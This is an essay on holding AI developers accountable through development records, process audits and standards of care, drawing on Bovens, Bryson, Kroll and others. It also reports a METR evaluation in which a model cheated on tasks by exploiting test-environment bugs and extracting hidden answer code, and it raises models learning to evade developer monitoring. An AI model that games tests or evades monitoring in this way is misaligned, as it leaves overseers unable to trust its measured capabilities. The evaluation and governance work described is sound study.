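# Auditable and transparent AI development as a basis for developer accountability

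## What holding an AI developer to account requires

AI accountability is the branch of AI governance that deals with who must answer for what an AI system does, and to whom. A system usually has a developer, which designs and trains it, and a deployer, which uses it on other people or in its own business. One company often does both. Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer is hard even with ordinary software, and most current AI systems make it harder because they acquire their behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a developer can inspect all of them without learning why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers call this opacity, a term that also covers the more ordinary case in which a company understands its system but keeps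 the information private.

Some researchers and lawmakers favour holding AI developers to account for their own conduct, even when nobody can explain why a model did something harmful. People at the company chose the training data, decided which tests to run, read the results and approved the release, and they can keep records of all this without understanding how the model works. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued for judging developers on roughly this basis. How far this approach succeeds depends first on what it means to hold someone to account.

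### Bovens's definition of accountability

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union. Bovens compared the popular concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

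An actor can be an official or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens included the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish. The body that investigates may also leave enforcement to another. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

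The scheme applies fairly easily to AI. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, names several possible forums for developers, including managers who review their work, stakeholder groups that start audits and publicise the results, and government regulators. Kun adds a step after the sanction, in which the system is updated, reasoning that accountability exists to improve future conduct as well as punish past conduct.

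Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug, a patient takes it, and a regulator investigates. The regulator may never learn why the model recommended that dose. It can still ask whether the developer tested the model on questions about medicines, what error rate the tests found, which staff saw the figure, and why they went ahead with the release. These questions concern human conduct, and the developer can answer them if someone recorded the answers at the time. The regulator also needs standards for judging the answers. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language-model applications, makes that requirement explicit by adding standards to the elements Bovens listed.

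Transparency means making information about a system, or how it was built, available to someone outside the team that built it. This is only part of accountability. Bovens regarded transparency as a prerequisite that "is not enough", because published information is not necessarily scrutinized by any specific forum. A developer that posts a safety document on its website informs the public but does not give readers a right to question the developer.

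Even privileged access can fall short of accountability. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also required its communications and legal staff to approve METR's post, and had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability. In Bovens's terms, METR had information and could ask questions, but it needed OpenAI's permission to publish parts of its judgement, and an unfavourable judgement carried no consequences.

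According to *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), records kept inside an organisation support public accountability only when someone is entitled to see them and someone, possibly a different party, has the power to sanction. Without those entitlements, the organisation can act as it chooses. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists how organisations can respond when people affected by an AI system demand an account: comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse altogether.

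### Transparency, auditability and explainability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency from two terms that often appear with it, explainability and auditability. Explainability concerns whether people can understand a system's workings and decisions. A system is auditable if it and the processes that produced it can be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards. This depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and a system can be auditable without being explainable. The two are not fully separate, however, since the paper also counts the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing.

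An example in the Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, British guidance for project teams, shows how auditability, explainability and transparency differ. A CV-filtering system rejects a job applicant, who wants assurance that it did not discriminate. The system's operators respond with logged records of the measures they took against bias during design, and with an account of the factors that decided this applicant's result. Auditability involves keeping reliable design records, explainability involves identifying the decisive factors, and transparency involves giving either to the applicant. If the filter is opaque, its operators may be unable to say truthfully which factors decided the result, but they can still produce the design records.

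Publishing a learned system's source code is usually not enough to show how its model was produced. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) points out that such a system involves two bodies of code, one that computes a statistical model from training data and one that runs the finished model on new cases. The parameter settings and quality measures that guided training are usually in neither. With some methods, even feeding in the same data in a different order produces a different model. An investigator who wants to know how the model was produced therefore needs a record of those choices, which only the developer can keep.

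Auditors can inspect a finished system's behaviour or internal workings (a model audit), or how the developer designed, trained, tested and released it (a process audit). *Auditing large language models* (2023) recommends that developers undergo both, though it calls an audit of the organisation a "governance audit". It also recommends separate audits for the applications that others build on their models.

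In a model audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model frequently cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It also wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether further training is simply teaching models to evade a developer's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to internal systems.

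Two reviews that METR published in October and November 2026 come closer to a process audit. They examined Anthropic's own assessment of risk, in the sections of its August 2026 Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. A full process audit would go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to see training processes, how computing power is allocated and governance records, and to interview staff. It concluded that auditing in this sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and few assessments looked at governance or safety culture.

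Accountability requires auditing both the model and how the developer built it. A test can show that a model gives dangerous medical advice without showing whether the developer knew. Minutes and approvals can prove that staff followed every procedure, but the model may still be dangerous.

### What records each stage of development can leave

*Accountability Capture* (2025), which builds on Bovens's model, argues that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. On that view, a development record is any lasting trace of how people made a system. Hauer and colleagues divide that process into eight phases, which can be condensed with little loss to six: purpose, data, training, testing, release and monitoring.

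Development begins with a purpose, which developers would naturally record in a requirements document, along with the conditions the system must work in and the risks they foresaw. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that admits 50 employees to a well-lit building. Such a system usually wouldn't work for finding criminals in video from public places, where the lighting is very different. If a deployer tries to use it that way anyway, the requirements document helps a forum decide whose mistake it was.

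The best-known record for data is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a set of questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions cover who funded the dataset, whether the people in it consented, what the crowdworkers earned and whether anyone kept the raw data. Gebru and colleagues worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers and wanted people to write the answers by hand, partly to make dataset creators think. They also stated that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that, in practice, public documentation covered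 a dataset's uses most fully and its collection and processing least, the stages an investigator would most want to see after a complaint about biased data.

A developer can keep a version history of training that includes the code, data and settings behind each run, and the differences between one version of the model and the next. The history should also include the reasons for the developer's choices. For example, the Alan Turing Institute suggests that when a team decides which features of the data a model may use, it should log who took part and why they chose those features.

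A model card summarizes for outsiders what a developer's tests measured, on which data and under which conditions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages in nine sections, including the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and its performance broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, separately and in combination. Without this breakdown, a good average can hide a high error rate for older women, for example. The proposal allowed for commercial secrecy by noting in its template that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and by not asking companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Because a model card is a summary, an auditor would also want the underlying test reports.

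A useful release record names the person who approved the release and preserves the evidence they had, along with any objections. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A dated approval file is one of the few places where such pressure might show.

Monitoring then produces usage logs, incident reports and notes of later changes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes functional audits, which check whether a system still performs as intended after release, from operational audits, which cover the surrounding infrastructure, including the logging. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

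The developer writes nearly all of this material about itself. A forum that relies on it needs a way to detect omissions and later edits. Tamper-evident logs expose edits but not omissions.

### An internal audit from start to finish

The most detailed early proposal for turning such records into an audit was *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Google and the Partnership on AI. It starts from the premise that the organisations that design and deploy algorithms can be accountable, but the algorithms themselves cannot, because they are neither moral nor legal agents. Outside auditors at the time could usually do little more than query a finished product. Raji and colleagues therefore designed an audit for a company's own employees to carry out before launch, with access to the engineers, the data and earlier versions of the model. They illustrated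 it with an invented consultancy with two clients, one wanting a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and the other a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it must satisfy. The product team hands over its requirements document, and the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the system at this point.
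2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who worked on the system and in what role, interview them, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. For the photo booth, the failures fall on autistic people and on people from cultures with other norms about smiling. For the screening tool, a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can end in a child's death.
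3. **Artefact collection.** The auditors work through a checklist of the documents that development should have produced, including datasheets and model cards. The datasheet for the photo booth's training images shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, beginning with the risks that the earlier analysis ranked highest. They then chart each risk by likelihood and severity. The photo booth turns out to work worse for some under-represented groups.
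5. **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on a plan. The photo booth can go ahead after retraining on more varied faces and the addition of an opt-in screen. The company may stall or cancel the screening tool.

All the documents go into an algorithmic design history file, which the auditors use to write a summary report. The file is modeled on the one that American medical device makers must keep to show that they followed controlled design procedures. It is meant to let a later reader reconstruct the key decisions, as the regulator in the chatbot example would need to do.

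The framework's main limit as a route to accountability, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge, is that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. The auditors are part of the company and judge it against its own declared principles, and management decides whether to act on their findings. Raji and colleagues therefore present internal audits as a complement to external scrutiny, to which they can supply documents. Another problem is that when documents are missing at the collection stage, the auditors may require the product team to write them retrospectively or may write them themselves. These documents help the audit proceed, but they are poor evidence of what staff knew when they made a decision. Both clients in the paper are also fictional, so it shows how such an audit would run but not that it prevents harm.

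### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle whether development records make developers answerable in practice. Philosophical and legal arguments can establish what it would be fair to demand of a developer, but not whether the demand works. Statutes show which duties lawmakers have attached to records and the penalties for breaching them, but not whether developers comply. Technical tests can measure whether someone could falsify a record unnoticed, or how often an auditor finds a flaw that researchers planted, but only under conditions the researchers chose.

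Surveys of what developers publish allow comparison between companies and over time, but they cannot reveal what a company omits or misstates. Experiments with auditors and developers can isolate the effect of a single change, such as deeper access. Interviews bring out motives and obstacles, usually from small groups of willing participants. Lawsuits and official investigations provide rarer evidence, in the form of records that a company was compelled to produce, but only from disputes that went that far. Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without human approval of each one, test this approach to accountability where humans have the least control. These incidents can prove that a type of failure occurs, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

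## The argument for judging developers by how they build

The case for holding developers to account for systems that nobody fully understands rests on three premises:

1. People choose an AI system's purpose, its data, its training methods, the tests it must pass and the moment of its release.
2. Developers can record these choices, and their reasons, at the time they make them.
3. An independent party can compare the recorded choices with a standard of care, meaning the care that a competent developer would take.

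If these premises hold, a developer can be held accountable for how it built a system even though no one can explain why the model behaves as it does. This conclusion covers only the developer's conduct and does not imply that developers should pay for every harm. A model can hurt someone even if its developer was careful. When a developer carelessly skipped a test, that test might not have caught the fault anyway, and with an opaque model it can be hard to tell.

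Several scholars published versions of this argument in 2018, when many critics of machine learning were asking for systems that could explain their own decisions.

### Bryson's comparison with banks and governments

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, a short essay for the United Nations University, argued that complexity, learning or autonomy does not put AI beyond accountability. She pointed out that banks and governments are full of people who learn and act autonomously, and whose brains are far harder to inspect than any machine. But societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping accounts and logs of who does what and why. Her 2020 handbook chapter, *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that an auditor who visits a company never asks how its employees' synapses work, but looks for a paper trail, or perhaps witnesses,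 to establish that people followed appropriate procedures.

Bryson's list of what developers should log is mostly ordinary software practice. It covers the code, including who wrote each piece, when and why, as well as the software and data libraries and the hardware that the team used during development. Developers should also document their testing before release, and monitor and maintain the system afterwards. Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, point to the records that companies already keep about their staff, such as access permissions and minutes of meetings where executives agree decisions. For machine learning, the handbook chapter lists the choice of learning algorithm, the training data, the point at which the developer considered the system ready for release, and the tests used to identify that point.

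Bryson would hold an organisation liable for damage unless it can prove it took due care. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company was careless, which is difficult when the company holds all the evidence. Under Bryson's rule, missing records count against the developer, so developers have a reason to keep records. She would place the liability on the company and opposes treating an AI system as a legal person, which she calls "the ultimate shell company". Her reason is that the law deters people through their fear of losing status, liberty or property, and no one knows how to build a machine that such losses would deter.

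InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026) reports a keynote in which Bryson took the same position. She said that nobody is going to audit what each neuron in a network does, and she described the audits in European digital law, including the EU AI Act, as process audits. They examine whether the company followed best practice, what tests it ran and how it knew the product was ready. She also rejected the idea that individual programmers should be liable, as a licensed doctor might be. A company that builds on another firm's model needs a contract that lets it recover damages from that firm, much as a car maker does with its suppliers.

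The comparison with banks is a good argument that accountability does not require a mechanical explanation of every decision, but it is weaker evidence that developers' procedures will work. Banks require two signatures on a large payment because they have long experience of how people steal and make mistakes. Developers have had only a few years to learn how large models fail, and they may not yet know which procedures are worth following. A bank also controls its staff partly through their fear of dismissal or prison. Bryson's own reasoning about deterrence implies that a developer cannot control a model this way.

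Bryson's favourite example of good practice is the driverless car. She wrote in 2018 that after every death involving one, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted its sensor readings and why it acted as it did. Bryson and Theodorou attribute this to the heavy regulation of the car industry. If the claim is right, it shows that detailed logging is feasible when regulators insist on it. However, these operating logs describe only what a car did shortly before a crash. An investigator would need development records to find out whether the company had tested the car enough. This kind of logging also works better for systems with separate components whose outputs engineers can read, a design that Bryson and Theodorou recommend, because a single large network gives an investigator fewer readable steps.

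### Asking for the reasons behind a model

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll made a more combative case in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He called the idea of an inherently inscrutable system a category error, because it places responsibility in the machine rather than with the people who judged the machine fit for a purpose. Those people must have had some reason to think it would work, and outsiders can ask what the reason was. When a system seems impenetrable to the people it affects, Kroll blamed the power of those who control it more than the technology.

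Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. Intensional understanding comes from its goals and design, which are roughly what a process audit examines. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects, as a model audit does. He wants both, partly because designers cannot foresee everything and partly because outsiders often cannot obtain the design records. His example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica studied its results and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

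In another of Kroll's examples, a lender trains a model to predict who will repay a loan, and the model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to be good risks. The correlation may be strong, since clothing reflects income. But good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower who understood the model could cheat it by buying a suit. Kroll says that a developer should discover this while validating the model and reject it. A developer who simply applied a learning algorithm to the data and released the result could not use its complexity as an excuse later. Kroll calls deploying inadequate technology in this way malpractice.

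The example assumes the developer can discover that the model relies on clothing. If the model is opaque, the developer might have to experiment, for instance by changing the clothes in applicants' photographs and nothing else. Kroll accepts that understanding a system may take careful experiments or new data, but his questions for developers go well beyond the model. He asks who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and whether a harmful outcome was specific to the chosen design or would have occurred under any of the alternatives.

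Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They distinguished inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules make no intuitive sense. They cited a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can understand that rule, but it is much harder to say whether an employer should use it to hire people. Explaining how the model works would not help, because that is already clear. People tend to fall back on intuition, which can lead them to reject sound patterns that seem strange and accept false ones that seem familiar.

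Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why a model is the way it is. An assessor needs to know which values and constraints shaped the project, how they affected the model, and how people use its outputs. A lender that wants to maximise profit will train its model to predict something different from a lender that wants to minimise defaults. A credit union with a community mission might send every applicant with a predicted default risk between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. A person who inspected only the finished model could easily miss the lender's choice of what to predict and the credit union's decision to use loan officers.

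Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical lawsuit. A lender uses social media data to score applicants, and the data predict default reliably. Journalists discover that the model disadvantages black applicants, some of whom sue. The lender must then show that business necessity justified the model, but its lead engineer cannot explain why social media activity would be related to repaying a loan. If the law required an intuitive link, the lender would lose there. With good documentation, the engineer might be able to show that the team had tried the model with and without the social media data and found that the data reduced the racial disparity. Or the documentation might show that more intuitive measures would have worked as well but cost far more to collect. Selbst and Barocas think the first reason is respectable and the second is harder to judge. In either case, the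 court would be considering the lender's actual reasons.

### Whether people choose what a model does

Bryson maintains that AI "only occurs by and with design", and that automating part of the design process does not make the product undesigned. This is hard to dispute as a description of what goes into a model, since somebody picked the data and decided when to stop training. But choosing the process is different from choosing the result, particularly when developers value machine learning because it finds patterns they did not anticipate. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap think this may leave nobody who can fairly be blamed.

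Kroll criticises appeals to the unforeseeable, which he says excuse a system's failures in advance. What a developer can foresee depends partly on whom it consults. He suggests that activists or journalism scholars might have foreseen the problem of fake news on social media well before programmers or product managers did. On this view, a developer surprised by a harm should have to say whom it consulted, and a record of the consultation is evidence of care.

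Bryson and Theodorou go further and claim that developers can easily restrict what a system learns and what it can access. They write that no chess program will shoot the person who comes to switch it off at night, because none has a representation of power switches or access to a gun. This argument is persuasive for a system with one narrow task, but much less so for a general-purpose model, which a developer sells for uses it has not listed and which a deployer may connect to email accounts and company databases. For example, probably nobody at OpenAI specified the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

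However, OpenAI did choose how to train the model and what to do once it learned of the cheating. An argument about conduct requires only the weaker premise that people choose a process and accept the risks that remain.

A more practical difficulty is that the people who made the choices may work for many organisations. In the survey *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), the philosopher Lechterman calls this the problem of many hands. Developers draw on other people's datasets and software, often without knowing where these came from, and others recombine and repackage the models. Better record-keeping would sometimes establish who contributed what. In other cases, Lechterman thinks, the chain is so long or convoluted that nobody could separate the contributions. Bryson would make the company that sold the product responsible and let it pursue its suppliers.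 This gives the injured person someone to sue, although the company may end up paying for a supplier's mistake if the supplier is insolvent or the contract was badly drafted.

### Whether developers can record their choices

According to Bryson's handbook chapter, records of design decisions and test results are easy to produce. Version-control software already stores the author and time of every change. Bryson and Theodorou concede that teams often misuse it by sharing logins, giving no reasons for their changes, or failing to note which version of a library or dataset they used. They describe the industry's disregard for where its software and data come from as scandalous, but see no technological reason it could not do better.

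Kroll also thinks information about the design process almost always exists in some form, even if only in the heads of the development team. He is less sure that ordinary working methods preserve it. Many software companies favour "agile" development, in which a team releases working software quickly and revises it continually. Kroll says this can leave no clear points at which anyone reviews progress or approves the work. The specification also keeps changing, so a later auditor may struggle to work out what the team was trying to build at a given time.

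*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) suggests how much the standard tools would have to change. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build, release or run software, 27 of them for serving AI models and agents. An AI product's behaviour depends on a combination of things, including the model version, the written instructions, the tools it can call and the sources it can search. To prove that a company released the same combination it tested, an auditor would want an identifier computed from the contents, so that any change to them changes the identifier. Azarang found no platform that produces such an identifier for the whole combination by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms do give the combination a version number, but that number can stay the same when the contents change.

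Azarang also describes a company's release system that approved an AI product based on fourteen evidence records, all of which left blank the field identifying the tested system. None of the release system's own checks detected this. Once an outside instrument had detected the fault, the repair took less than a week, which lends some support to Bryson's view that the technical problem is small. The survey covers what platforms say they record by default, not what a determined developer could add, but it implies that a developer relying on the defaults may be unable to prove, after an accident, which system it had tested.

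Reasons are harder to record than facts. Software can log who changed a setting and when, but a person has to explain why, and that person may be thinking about a future lawsuit. Selbst and Barocas would like to see values documented, including a lender's attitude to regulation, which might be to "get away with as much as possible", but few lenders would put that in writing. Selbst and Barocas also rely on lawsuits, in which lawyers can question the developers directly about what they chose and why, and compare the answers with the files.

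### Seeing a system and knowing it

Even a complete and honest record has to be useful to the person who reads it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues against the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. It lists ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to development records.

An organisation can comply with a demand for openness by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important part. Ananny and Crawford give the example of a body that answers a records request by printing the records on hundreds of reams of paper. Exposure may also achieve nothing if the organisation is powerful enough to ignore the embarrassment, as they say the data-broker industry has been. Transparency tends to leave individuals to find and interpret the information, and they may have neither the time nor the skill.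 A disclosure, like an audit finding, can also soon be out of date.

Ananny and Crawford's most awkward example for defenders of process audits is Google's photo app, which labelled black people as gorillas. They write that the engineers of such image-recognition systems had total access to the design and still could not say precisely where the problem lay. They conclude that inspectors should examine the relations between a system's code, data, users and institutions, because no single part contains the whole explanation.

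Bryson and Kroll can accept much of this criticism. Bryson and Theodorou state that transparency should provide enough information to hold people responsible, and that its goal "is never complete comprehension". How much information is enough depends on who is looking and what their duties are. Kroll puts little weight on publishing source code, and he observes that a system can stay opaque in practice because the authorities fail to act on data they already have. The objections about excessive paperwork and shameless companies are strongest against transparency without a forum. An auditor who can question staff is more likely to find the relevant page, and a fine does not depend on the company feeling ashamed.

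The photo app is a harder case, but its engineers could still tell a process auditor whether the company had tested it on enough pictures of people with dark skin before release. Ananny and Crawford mention that Google's system had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs, so an investigator could also ask who knew about those errors and what they did next. Without anyone having to locate the fault inside the model, the answers would establish whether the company had been careless, though they would not tell the engineers how to fix the app.

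The objection that a system extends beyond its developer is harder to answer. Selbst and Barocas note that the makers of COMPAS designed it to work out which prisoners would need more social services after release. Courts later used it to decide whom to detain before trial. A perfect record of the original development would be little help in judging whether the score suited pretrial detention. Somebody would need to keep a second record where the system is deployed, and the developer may have no control over whether anyone does.

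### Where the standard of care comes from

Even a competent auditor with complete records needs a standard to compare them with. Lechterman argues that the main purpose of accountability is to verify that people have complied with principles "once those principles are settled", and that no theory of accountability can supply the principles. After a disaster at a chemical plant, the victims can appeal to established rules about negligence and pollution. For AI, he wrote in 2021, the equivalent standards were immature, unclear or disputed. One study had counted 84 separate attempts to state ethical principles for AI by 2019. Lechterman thinks that having so many standards can make accountability worse, because companies can pick the one that burdens them least.

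The disagreement is partly about values. A developer might build a credit-scoring model with good intentions, and the model might widen access to loans yet still treat some applicants unfairly. People differ about how far the intentions and results excuse the unfair treatment. Lechterman is also wary of leaving such questions to a developer's duty of care. He thinks engineers lack the authority to decide whether a system should merely avoid worsening existing inequalities or actively counteract them. He would train them to notice these issues and pass them on to others.

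Kroll's work and that of Selbst and Barocas illustrate how two reviewers could agree on every fact in a developer's records and still reach opposite verdicts, even though all three authors favour documentation. If the lender in Kroll's example had kept excellent records showing that using clothing data reduced the racial disparity in its loans, a reviewer who followed Kroll would probably still reject the model, because clothing does not cause anyone to repay a debt. Selbst and Barocas would at least want the lender's reason to count, because they think that forbidding strange but reliable patterns can preserve the discrimination that a rule was meant to prevent.

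Bryson replies that societies already have ways of producing standards. In her handbook chapter, she writes that expertise and precedent together determine which development processes are adequate for a product. Bryson and Theodorou say that companies can answer for harms from entirely new kinds of technology, up to the point set by "community standards of good practice". If most companies refuse to sell their users' data because it seems plainly unethical, a company that sells it has violated a standard its own industry recognises.

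Judging developers by industry custom works well against outliers but badly when the whole industry is careless. Bryson and Theodorou allege that companies are careless in how they track their software and data, and they want governments to hold companies accountable for those practices, so custom cannot be the only standard they have in mind. The problem is greater for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that their own habits largely make up the custom. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that standards for working with outside assessors were only beginning to form, and that developers could substantially influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether anyone published it.

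Kroll would like software to have an equivalent of professional malpractice. The medical profession punishes doctors who fall below a standard of practice, even though no doctor can foresee every outcome. To commit malpractice, a developer would have to cause a bad outcome that more responsible behaviour could have avoided, rather than just make a mistake. But Kroll admitted in the same article that the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored", which leaves a large gap in an argument meant to let outsiders judge developers.

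Selbst and Barocas offer the most plausible way to develop the missing standard, which is to start with the records and let the standard emerge from them. As a type of flaw becomes well known, checking for it becomes part of ordinary care, and courts may eventually have enough examples to apply a rule of negligence. Lechterman argues similarly at the end of his chapter that documentation helps people find problems and refine their standards, and that people already widely agree about basic rights and obvious harms. His disagreement with Bryson is therefore smaller than it first appears. A forum can already condemn a developer for inventing test results or ignoring a danger its own staff reported, but it has much less basis for judging one that honestly ran the same tests as everyone else if those tests turn out to be poor.

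### When the developer cannot say why its tests are adequate

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug had asked it 3,000 questions about medicines before release and received no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous answers was below about one in a thousand. If the public then asked a million such questions a day, the chatbot could still give nearly a thousand dangerous answers daily despite its perfect test score.

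Even that estimate assumes that the test questions were a fair sample of what users ask, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Bryson points out that the law already judges uncertain outcomes by their probability, as in medicine. But a drug trial enrols patients chosen to resemble those who will take the drug, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may have no good evidence for either assumption. Without it, the developer can tell a regulator what it tested and what it found, but can't explain why it thought that was enough.

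If due diligence means following industry custom, the developer may escape blame by showing that its competitors run similar tests, since the regulator has no agreed standard requiring more. The developer has given an account and the forum has questioned it, so the process has the form of accountability, but the patient might reasonably wonder what purpose it served.

In her keynote, Bryson proposed a stricter rule, that a company should not deliver a product if it cannot tell whether the system's outputs are acceptable. Kroll likewise rejects the idea that developers need only make their best effort. If the law adopted this view, courts would judge the decision to release, and a developer who said it did not know whether its tests were adequate would be admitting fault. This version of the argument still holds because it requires only a record of what the developer knew about the limits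 of its evidence when it released the product, not an explanation of the model or a perfect test.

Azarang's distinction between traceability and justifiability fits this version of the argument. Traceability concerns how the pieces of a development process relate to one another, while justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time justified the release, so a check for it can stop a release. Azarang proposes formal checks, which can establish that the test results belong to the released system and that approval came after the evidence, but not that the tests were any good.

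Applied literally, the strict rule might prevent the release of almost any general-purpose model, since nobody can show that a finite set of tests covers an unlimited range of uses. Lechterman warns that bans on AI also sacrifice its benefits, such as driverless cars that might save some of the 36,000 people who die on American roads each year. He would vary the standards by use, demanding far more of a system that helps sentence criminals than of one that composes music. Someone then has to decide how much unexplained risk is tolerable in each case. Legislators and courts can use development records to inform that decision, but the records alone can't settle it.

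Bryson's reversed burden of proof offers a compromise. The developer may release the chatbot, but must pay if someone is hurt and it cannot justify its tests. This makes the party that chose to accept the uncertainty liable for the harm, provided that courts demand more than proof that it did what its competitors did. Records would still matter a great deal, because a regulator could use them to distinguish careful developers from careless ones without knowing how their models work. For example, one developer might have known that its medical tests were weak, blocked questions about dosage and watched the early conversations closely, while another saw the same results and launched on schedule.

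## The argument that nobody can fairly answer for autonomous learning systems

Development records can show whether a developer was careless, but machines can hurt people even when their developers were careful. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns for itself, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does. If he is right, an investigator could review all of a developer's records and still find nobody who can fairly be blamed.

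### Matthias's argument from lost control

Matthias begins with a common view in moral philosophy, that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual, written or implicit, that determines who meets these conditions. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the consequences. For example, people who burn down their own house with a candle are to blame for the fire, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is to blame because nobody expects candles to explode.

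In some accidents, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Neither the technician nor anyone else is at fault, so society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. Matthias expected learning machines to make such cases more common, because their makers lose control of them in stages.

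A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one, but the designer of a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces the designer's control further if it continues after delivery, because the machine keeps changing and the designer has to let it make mistakes so that it can learn from them. If the machine also moves around the world or the internet, the designer cannot see what it does and may hear of a fault too late to intervene.

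One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually approach the best possible figure, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly held responsible. He thinks society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, and that giving them up is unrealistic because simpler machines can't do jobs like planetary exploration and automated diagnosis.

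The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. When a developer stops training a language model before releasing it, customers at least receive the model that was tested, although no set of tests covers everything they might do with it. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift if the manual did not properly warn of its dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is central to judging developers by their conduct, because people choose to sell the product and how to word the warning, and those choices leave documents behind.

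### Barriers older than machine learning

Long before machines could learn, people suffered harms that nobody answered for. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six locations. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the American regulator restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after these accidents.

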